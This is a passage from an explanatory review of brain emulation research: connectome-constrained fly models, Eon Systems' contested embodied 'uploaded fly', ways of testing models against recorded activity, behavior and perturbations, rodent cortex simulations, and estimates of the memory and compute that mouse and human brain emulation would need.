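Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, let cell types differ, and found their properties by training. Their model covers 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the visual system that detects motion. Many of these neurons don't spike, so the voltage changes smoothly:

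$$\tau_i \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + V_i^{rest} + \sum_j w_{ij}\max(0, V_j) + e_i$$

The term $e_i$ is the light reaching a photoreceptor. The weight $w_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$, multiplied by a sign and a strength per synapse. Neurons of the same type share a time constant and a resting potential, and connections between the same two types share a sign and a strength. This leaves 734 unknown values, whereas a model without the connectome would have more than a million.

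The team trained the model on film clips to estimate the direction and speed of motion at each point of the image. They kept recordings of neural activity out of the training so they could use them for testing. They trained 50 versions from different starting values and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. The median prediction of those ten correctly identified whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly to increases or decreases in light. The model also predicted that the neurons called T4 and T5 detect motion.

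Both the wiring and the training were necessary. With the right wiring but random parameters, the model still predicted the light preferences but did poorly on the direction of motion. Even with both, parameter degeneracy remained. In one group of trained models, a T4 subtype preferred upward motion, as it does in real flies, and the average task error was 5.297. In another group it preferred downward motion, and the error was 5.316. A difference of less than 0.4% is a weak basis for choosing between opposite mechanisms, but measuring the subtype's preferred direction in a fly is enough to decide between them. That measurement also determines the light preferences of two cell types that provide input to the subtype.

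The success may not carry over to every circuit. In tests on artificial networks, predictions based only on which neurons connect were good when connections were sparse (a median correlation of 0.85 when 10% of possible connections existed) and poor when they were dense (0.38 at 80%). Adding connection strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 in both cases. Fly synapse counts give relative strengths, so this model falls somewhere between knowing only the connections and knowing their strengths too.

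### Eon Systems' embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, connected both models to a virtual body. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Eon's chief executive, Andregg (2026), announced "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". The percentage matches the share of correct predictions in Shiu's study, which did not measure an embodied fly's behavior. A launch text quoted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* gave the disembodied model's accuracy as 95%, which happens to match the figure from the screen of 106 cell types.

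Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Contact with virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds, and software reads the activity of a few neurons that normally carry commands to the body. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, and the cycle repeats.

The brain model selects actions. A neuron called oDN1 sets the forward speed, two others steer, and MN9 triggers feeding. Separate controllers, which engineers had trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord, produce much of this movement, and the model includes none of them. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. They also describe the visual activity as "somewhat decorative"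 because it has little influence on the fly's behavior.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) argues that a short script telling the fly to groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk could produce much the same video. Srinivas Turaga, a coauthor of the visual model, said in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Shiu partly agreed and told the magazine he might prefer to call the result a digital twin or an embodied model.

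Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington made the point with an experiment in *The digital sphinx* (2026). They connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a fly body and trained an artificial network to translate worm motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked realistically. Reviewers at the journal eLife considered the result a vivid warning but asked for missing controls, such as a shuffled or random network in place of the worm's. One also pointed out that the worm's nervous system produces its own rhythms, which the trained network may have used.

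Eon's fly needs the same kind of control. Shiu's earlier shuffling result suggests that a fly with scrambled wiring would rarely start feeding, so the connectome probably matters for choosing that action. But Eon's account doesn't include this test, and the fly's realistic walking is evidence only for its walking controller.

Newer connectomes cover the missing nerve cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) found that the main influence on motor neurons comes from sensory neurons in the same part of the body. A model that only sends simple commands down from the brain leaves out these local loops. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain presented a map of a male fly's central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. The research campus HHMI Janelia, Google and partners made the map, which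 has about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026).

Hobbyists soon used the male connectome to play video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the available code and found that most of the demonstrations don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The one that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber works on a single track and makes little use of what the fly sees. Mineault, who contributed to the State of Brain Emulation Report, still considers the nerve cord a potential "game changer", because it gives modelers a biological route from the brain to the body.

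### Testing against recorded activity

The preprint discusses several ways to test a brain model. One starting point is Sandberg and Bostrom's standard that a model's errors should stay below the brain's own noise. To apply it, researchers can repeat the same stimulus and measure how much an animal's responses vary. But recording errors and unmeasured changes in hunger or arousal add to the measured variability, which makes the test easier to pass.

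ZAPBench, a benchmark for models of the larval zebrafish, uses a fixed prediction task. As the preprint describes it, a model receives 10 seconds of calcium imaging and has to predict the next 30, for more than 70,000 neurons. The score is the mean absolute error, the average gap between the predicted activity $\hat{y}$ and the recorded activity $y$ over $N$ neurons and $T$ time steps:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|\hat{y}_{i,t} - y_{i,t}|$$

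This makes models easy to compare, but it can favor models that predict too little activity. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 1 for one second and 0 for the other 29. A model that predicts silence throughout has an average error of 1/30. A model that predicts the burst one second late has an average error of 2/30, even though it correctly predicted that a burst would occur. The recordings also have only about one sample per second, too few to show whether a model predicts individual spikes correctly. As with BAAIWorm's correlation matrix, a good score wouldn't show that the model correctly represents the causes of the activity.

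### Testing behavior and causes

Zador and colleagues proposed an embodied Turing test in 2023. A virtual animal passes if its behavior is indistinguishable from that of the real one, for example when an artificial beaver builds a dam or a simulated fly dodges a threat. The preprint describes the test as more of a concept than a finished benchmark. The test deliberately excludes what happens inside the model, so passing it would show at most that the model is a good simulation. The digital sphinx shows how easily a trained body can pass a simple version. Harder tasks in unfamiliar surroundings would rule out more impostors, including the short script.

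Perturbation tests examine causes directly by comparing the effects of the same intervention in the animal and in the model, as Shiu and colleagues did. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this to the whole fly brain. The "effectome" would list how strongly each neuron directly affects every other in a living fly.

Hidden inputs make these effects hard to measure. Suppose neuron $X$ affects neuron $Y$ with strength $\beta$, an unseen neuron $Z$ drives both, and a randomly flickering laser adds activity $L$ to $X$ alone:

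$$X = L + Z, \qquad Y = \beta X + Z$$

If $\beta$ is zero and $L$ and $Z$ vary equally, an ordinary regression of $Y$ on $X$ gives 0.5, an effect that doesn't exist. But the laser's flicker is unrelated to $Z$, so researchers can recover the true effect by comparing how each neuron varies with the laser:

$$\beta = \frac{\text{cov}(L, Y)}{\text{cov}(L, X)}$$

Statisticians call $L$ an instrumental variable. Estimating all of the roughly 10 billion possible effects this way would take an impractical amount of data. Pospisil and colleagues therefore use the connectome as a first guess, assuming that neurons with no synapse between them have little or no direct effect on each other. About 99.99% of pairs have no synapse. Enough data can still override the guess. In simulations, using the connectome this way reduced the error at least tenfold.

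They also used the connectome to choose which neurons to stimulate first. The ten activity patterns predicted to affect the brain most each depend mainly on about 50 neurons, few enough for a targeted experiment. So far the method has worked only in simulation, and it approximates the brain as a linear system. Its estimates may also change with the brain's state, so a model that matches them in a resting fly could still be inaccurate for a flying one.

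Researchers can also build perturbations into a model's training. Cowley and colleagues silenced 23 types of visual neuron in male flies, one type at a time, and recorded 459 courting pairs. They then trained a model on the flies' behavior, switching off the unit that corresponded to the silenced neurons. The model was not trained on neural recordings, yet its units' activity had a 35% correlation with that of real neurons.

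### Why the authors want a suite of tests

Shiu's model shows why a single score would mislead. It predicts the effects of activating or silencing a neuron well, but it would predict no activity at all in a resting fly, because none of its neurons fire without stimulation. A network trained only on recordings might forecast activity well but fail to predict what happens when a neuron is silenced.

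The preprint therefore recommends combining activity prediction, embodied behavior and perturbation experiments, much as AI researchers test language models on hundreds of tasks. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) adds that tests should compare internal dynamics even when the animal isn't performing a task, for instance by checking whether a digital fly has the same internal compass as a real one.

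No such suite exists yet. In the meantime, the preprint rates existing models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, including plasticity and neuromodulation. These ratings make it easy to see what a model lacks, but they are the authors' judgments, even for Shiu's model. A model can also include plasticity or neuromodulation and get it wrong, so its predictions still need to be tested even if it rates highly for including them.

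## Mouse and human brains: missing measurements and computing power

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fruit fly. Researchers have densely reconstructed only about 0.2% of its brain, a cubic millimeter of visual cortex. Modeling more than that requires inferring most of the connections. Two large projects have done so for parts of the rodent cortex, the brain's outer layer.

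### Two models of the cortex

The Blue Brain Project began work on simulating rat cortex in 2005, before large connectomes existed. Its 2024 model has 4.2 million neurons, roughly 2% of a rat's total, and 14.2 billion synapses. As Zanichelli and colleagues describe it, the team placed 60 types of neuron at the densities experimenters had reported, divided each neuron into compartments, and adjusted its ion channels to match laboratory recordings. They then looked for places where one neuron's axon (its output fiber) passed close to another's dendrites, treated these as possible synapses, and deleted many until the density matched measurements. They substituted noise for inputs from outside the modeled region.

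The model's spontaneous activity resembled that of living animals, and its responses to simulated whisker movements had realistic timing. But whisker movements mainly activate the barrel cortex, which lies outside the part of the cortex the model represents. The team also filled gaps in the rat data with measurements from mice. They recreated five laboratory experiments but used two of them to calibrate the model, which leaves at most three as independent tests.

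In 2021 the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that Blue Brain's method yields only "possible connectomes", which are realistic in their statistics but not in their individual connections. The objection is serious because two neurons whose branches come close do not always connect. In Shiu's fly model, sugar almost never activated the feeding neuron after the team shuffled the connection weights, so realistic statistics would not have been enough there. Blue Brain's method is better suited to studying how much of the cortex's activity follows from its cell types, densities and shapes. If many networks built by the same rules behave alike, the behavior doesn't depend on exactly which neurons connect.

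Billeh and colleagues (2020) modeled a smaller piece of cortex at the Allen Institute, where Arkhipov has led the mouse modeling. Their column of mouse visual cortex has about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 point neurons so that cells at the edge still receive input from neighbors. A separate module converts any film clip into the spikes that the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, would send to the cortex. The team inferred the connections from physiological data, then adjusted them layer by layer until the firing matched recordings from living mice.

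They showed the model moving stripes and compared its firing rates and its preferences for direction and orientation with those of real neurons. They also altered the circuit to see which versions fit best. This led to several predictions about the wiring of the visual cortex, and independent experiments confirmed some of them.

In 2023 Rimehaug and colleagues compared the model with another measurement, current source density, which shows at what depths in the cortex current flows into and out of cells. The model did not match, and they improved the match by changing connection weights and adding feedback connections. The original model had therefore produced realistic firing with the wrong currents, a case of parameter degeneracy. Because the team used the current measurements to correct the model, they can no longer serve as an independent test of it.

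Wang and colleagues (2025) left the wiring out of their model. They trained an artificial network on 900 minutes of recordings from 67,000 visual cortex neurons in mice watching films. The network predicted responses to new films, and it did better with a core trained on eight mice than with a separate network trained for each mouse. By the report's definitions, this is a simulation. The model needs recordings from every neuron it predicts, and nobody has such recordings for most of the mouse brain.

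### Predicting function from structure

Better microscopes may not solve that problem, because light scatters in brain tissue and researchers can see individual cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimeters of a mouse's brain. The largest recordings cover about a million neurons. Schons calculates that sampling every mouse neuron 200 times per second would produce 14 billion measurements per second. Sampling a million neurons 20 times per second produces 20 million, which is 700 times fewer. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the capacity to collect this data has grown about fivefold per decade. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 40 years, if someone finds a way to image deep tissue.

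Mapping the wiring does not face this limit, because researchers can slice preserved tissue and image it for as long as they need. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose a detour through small animals:

1. Record and perturb the neurons of a small brain, then map the wiring and key molecules of the same brain.
2. Train a program to predict from the structure how each neuron and synapse behaves, and test it on recordings it has not seen.
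3. Apply the program to the connectome of a mouse or a human, to fill in the values that nobody can record.

As evidence that this could work, Schons cites a 2021 study by Holler and colleagues, who combined electrical recordings from slices of mouse somatosensory cortex with electron microscopy and found that a synapse's size predicts its strength. A connectome that includes synapse sizes could therefore supply synapse strength, one of the values that Blue Brain and Billeh's team had to infer. But the study covers one property in one region, in tissue cut off from its normal inputs. A neuron's response to its combined input also depends on its ion channels, which can't be inferred from synapse size. Schons says it is unclear whether such predictions carry over to other individuals, regions or species, and calls the approach "speculative and unproven".

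Results from small animals are also a reason for caution. The signals that Randi and colleagues measured in the worm often differed from predictions based on its wiring. Rules learned in one species can fail in another. Glutamate is the main excitatory transmitter in the mammalian cortex, but Shiu's fly model made better predictions when it treated glutamate as inhibitory. A map of the receptors at each synapse could resolve such cases, but no connectome includes one yet.

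Nobody knows how much data the program would need. Schons suggests recording two separate cubic millimeters in each mouse for about 10 hours each. One would be in the same region in many mice, so that researchers can compare individuals, and the other's location would vary between mice. He gives 100, 1,000 and 10,000 cubic-millimeter-hours as possible requirements for a working prototype. At 20 per mouse, that means 5, 50 or 500 mice. He hopes the price will fall to between $0.5 million and $5 million per cubic millimeter, which would put the total between $5 million and $5 billion. The first such dataset, MICrONS, cost about $100 million for a single cubic millimeter. Many neurons are several millimeters long, so each cube would miss part of their input.

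### Estimates of memory and arithmetic

Zanichelli and colleagues base their whole-brain estimates on the same two models as their per-neuron figures, with LIF neurons at the low end and five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons at the high end. A model with hundreds of compartments per neuron would need far more computing power, so the high end is not an upper limit. Both models leave out long-term plasticity, neuromodulation and glia. The estimates cover only running a finished model, because the researchers found no reliable way to estimate the computing power needed to fit one.

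In the preprint, each mouse neuron and its synapses take up 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory:

$$70\text{ million} \times 15\text{ to }30\text{ KB} \approx 1\text{ to }2\text{ TB}$$

Large simulations now often run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations in parallel. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes of memory, so four to eight could hold the mouse model. For a human brain's 86 billion neurons, the same calculation gives 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). The January 2026 release gives 1 to 3 petabytes, which would require about 3,500 to 10,400 of these GPUs. Schons's figures of 20 GPUs for a mouse and 20,000 for a human are higher, but would be consistent with older GPUs that have 80 gigabytes each.

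The preprint of the report estimates that simulating a mouse brain requires around 0.1 petaFLOP/s, or $10^{14}$ operations per second. In the January 2026 release, Zanichelli and colleagues raise this to between 5 and 10 petaFLOP/s, 50 to 100 times as much, and put the human brain at about 10 exaFLOP/s ($10^{19}$). Neither their online summary nor *Data Repository* (Zanichelli and Schons, 2025), which presents the report's datasets, explains the change.

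A likely explanation is that the versions make different assumptions about how often the computer updates each synapse. The January release's figures for synapse density and brain volume imply about 3,000 synapses per mouse neuron. Simulations commonly update everything every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times per second. If each update takes two to five operations, the whole brain needs

$$70\text{ million} \times 3{,}000 \times 10{,}000 \times (2\text{ to }5) \approx 4\text{ to }10\text{ petaFLOP/s}$$

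This is close to the January figure. The preprint allows at most 4 million operations a second for each neuron and its synapses, but updating 3,000 synapses at every step would take 30 million updates a second, so its estimate can't include them all. Schons's essay seems to mix the two approaches. It gives 1 to 10 million operations per neuron, which adds up to less than 1 petaFLOP/s for a mouse, but a footnote gives 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s.

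Either way, the uncertainty about biological detail is much larger. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave a range of $10^{15}$ to $10^{30}$ FLOP/s for the human brain, depending on how much detail an emulation needs. The January figure of $10^{19}$ lies toward the low end because it is based on fairly simple models, and nobody has ruled out the higher figures.

### Why moving data takes longer than calculating

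Some existing clusters have enough arithmetic power to meet the estimate for a human brain. According to the preprint, Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs built by xAI, can theoretically reach 100 exaFLOP/s at low numerical precision. But a GPU must fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them, and simulating a synapse takes very little calculation for each number fetched.

Suppose a GPU stores 288 gigabytes of a mouse brain model and can read 8 terabytes per second, about the speed of a Blackwell Ultra. Reading all the data once takes 36 milliseconds. If the model has to update every 0.1 milliseconds and each update reads all the data, it runs 360 times slower than the mouse brain, however fast the GPU can multiply. Four to eight GPUs could store a mouse brain model but couldn't run it in real time this way.

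The gap between computing speed and data movement has been growing for decades. Every two years, peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6 and bandwidth between chips by 1.4. Over ten years, these rates compound to a 243-fold gain in arithmetic speed, but only about a 10-fold gain in memory bandwidth and a 5-fold gain in bandwidth between chips.

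Connections between chips cause further delays, because a spike on one chip may affect neurons on thousands of other chips, which have to wait for it. *Computational characteristics and hardware implications of brain tissue simulations* (2019), an analysis from the Swiss university EPFL, identifies the delay in these connections as the root cause of a significant slowdown when a simulation runs across many machines.

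Event-driven simulation avoids much of this work by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. Between spikes, the synapse's effect follows a known curve, so the computer can calculate its value at any moment in one step. If the sending neuron fires five times per second, the synapse needs five updates per second instead of 10,000. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this reduces the computation for a whole brain by at least two orders of magnitude. The saving shrinks in dense, highly active networks, where keeping track of the spikes adds substantial computation. Hodgkin-Huxley neurons are hard to simulate this way because their channels change continuously, although their synapses can still be event-driven.

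Intel's Hala Point, a machine built for this kind of computing, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. It has 16 times as many neurons as a mouse brain but fewer synapses in total, because each artificial neuron has only about 110.

### What the largest runs have shown

The largest simulation that Zanichelli and colleagues describe included all 86 billion neurons of a human brain. Lu and colleagues, working with the mathematician Jianfeng Feng at Fudan University, published the simulation in 2024. They used point neurons and estimated the connections from an MRI scan of Feng's brain, though MRI can't show individual cells. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about 10 hours on 14,012 GPUs, 120 times slower than real time. Schons attributes the slowdown mainly to communication between the GPUs.

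The team also had to simplify the model to fit it on the cluster. Each neuron had about 600 synapses on average, which Schons puts at five to ten times too few. With 16 gigabytes per GPU, the cluster had about 2.6 kilobytes of memory per neuron, less than a fifth of the report's lowest estimate. The brain scan predicted from the model's spikes correlated moderately with Feng's real scans. Each point in a scan averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons over one to three seconds, so the comparison can't show whether individual neurons behave correctly.

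A newer simulation had fewer neurons but more detail. Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a model of the whole mouse cortex at rest, which the institute and Japanese partners ran on the supercomputer Fugaku and announced for a conference in November 2025. The model has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 brain regions. It includes about 14% as many neurons as a mouse's brain. Each has about 2,600 synapses on average, a far more realistic number than in the Fudan model. Nobody has a synapse-level map of a whole mouse cortex, so the model is not an exact copy, although the Allen Institute calls it a "virtual copy". The simulation is strong evidence that supercomputers can handle detailed neurons on this scale, but much weaker evidence about whether the model behaves like a mouse's cortex.

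### Data as the main barrier, and the forecast

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main barrier to better emulations is a lack of experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. The evidence supports this conclusion for small brains. Schons notes that a single chip from the 1980s could simulate about 2,000 simple neurons, more than six times as many as a worm has, and that gaming hardware can now simulate a fly's brain.

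The claim is less convincing for mammals, partly because the computing estimates exclude fitting the model to data. At the speed of the Fudan run, fitting a human-scale model by running it 1,000 times through five minutes of data would take 10,000 hours, or about 14 months on 14,000 GPUs. Using more data would take longer.

Algorithms are also a barrier, because no existing program can predict function from structure. The executive summary of the January release, in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched*, calls for better methods of doing this and more data from perturbation experiments.

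*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an outside assessment based mainly on the State of Brain Emulation Report, distinguishes scanning a brain from learning the rules by which its neurons compute and change. Even a perfect scan is useless without those rules. Both tasks require data, but cheaper connectomes would help mainly with scanning.

Zanichelli and colleagues think emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of flies and small fish, could arrive within the decade and cost low hundreds of millions of dollars. Schons expects a well-validated model in three to eight years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* repeated that range for the zebrafish and the fly in May 2026. Schons bases his estimate on trends and dozens of conversations with experts, which is weak evidence in a field where Dalrymple wrongly expected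 worm emulation to be solved by 2020.

Schons's own budget comes to about $100 million. It includes $25 million for recording 50 whole brains, $50 million for their connectomes and $10 million mainly for a virtual body. He considers the cost of computers negligible. He gives no figures for lasting changes in connections or for neuromodulators because he finds those costs too uncertain to guess. His definition of a faithful emulation includes both, so the full cost of one would be higher.

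If emulating a small brain succeeds, Schons optimistically estimates that a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He doubts that AI will speed this up much, because many of the slow steps involve handling tissue. He also says that costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, as late as the 2090s.
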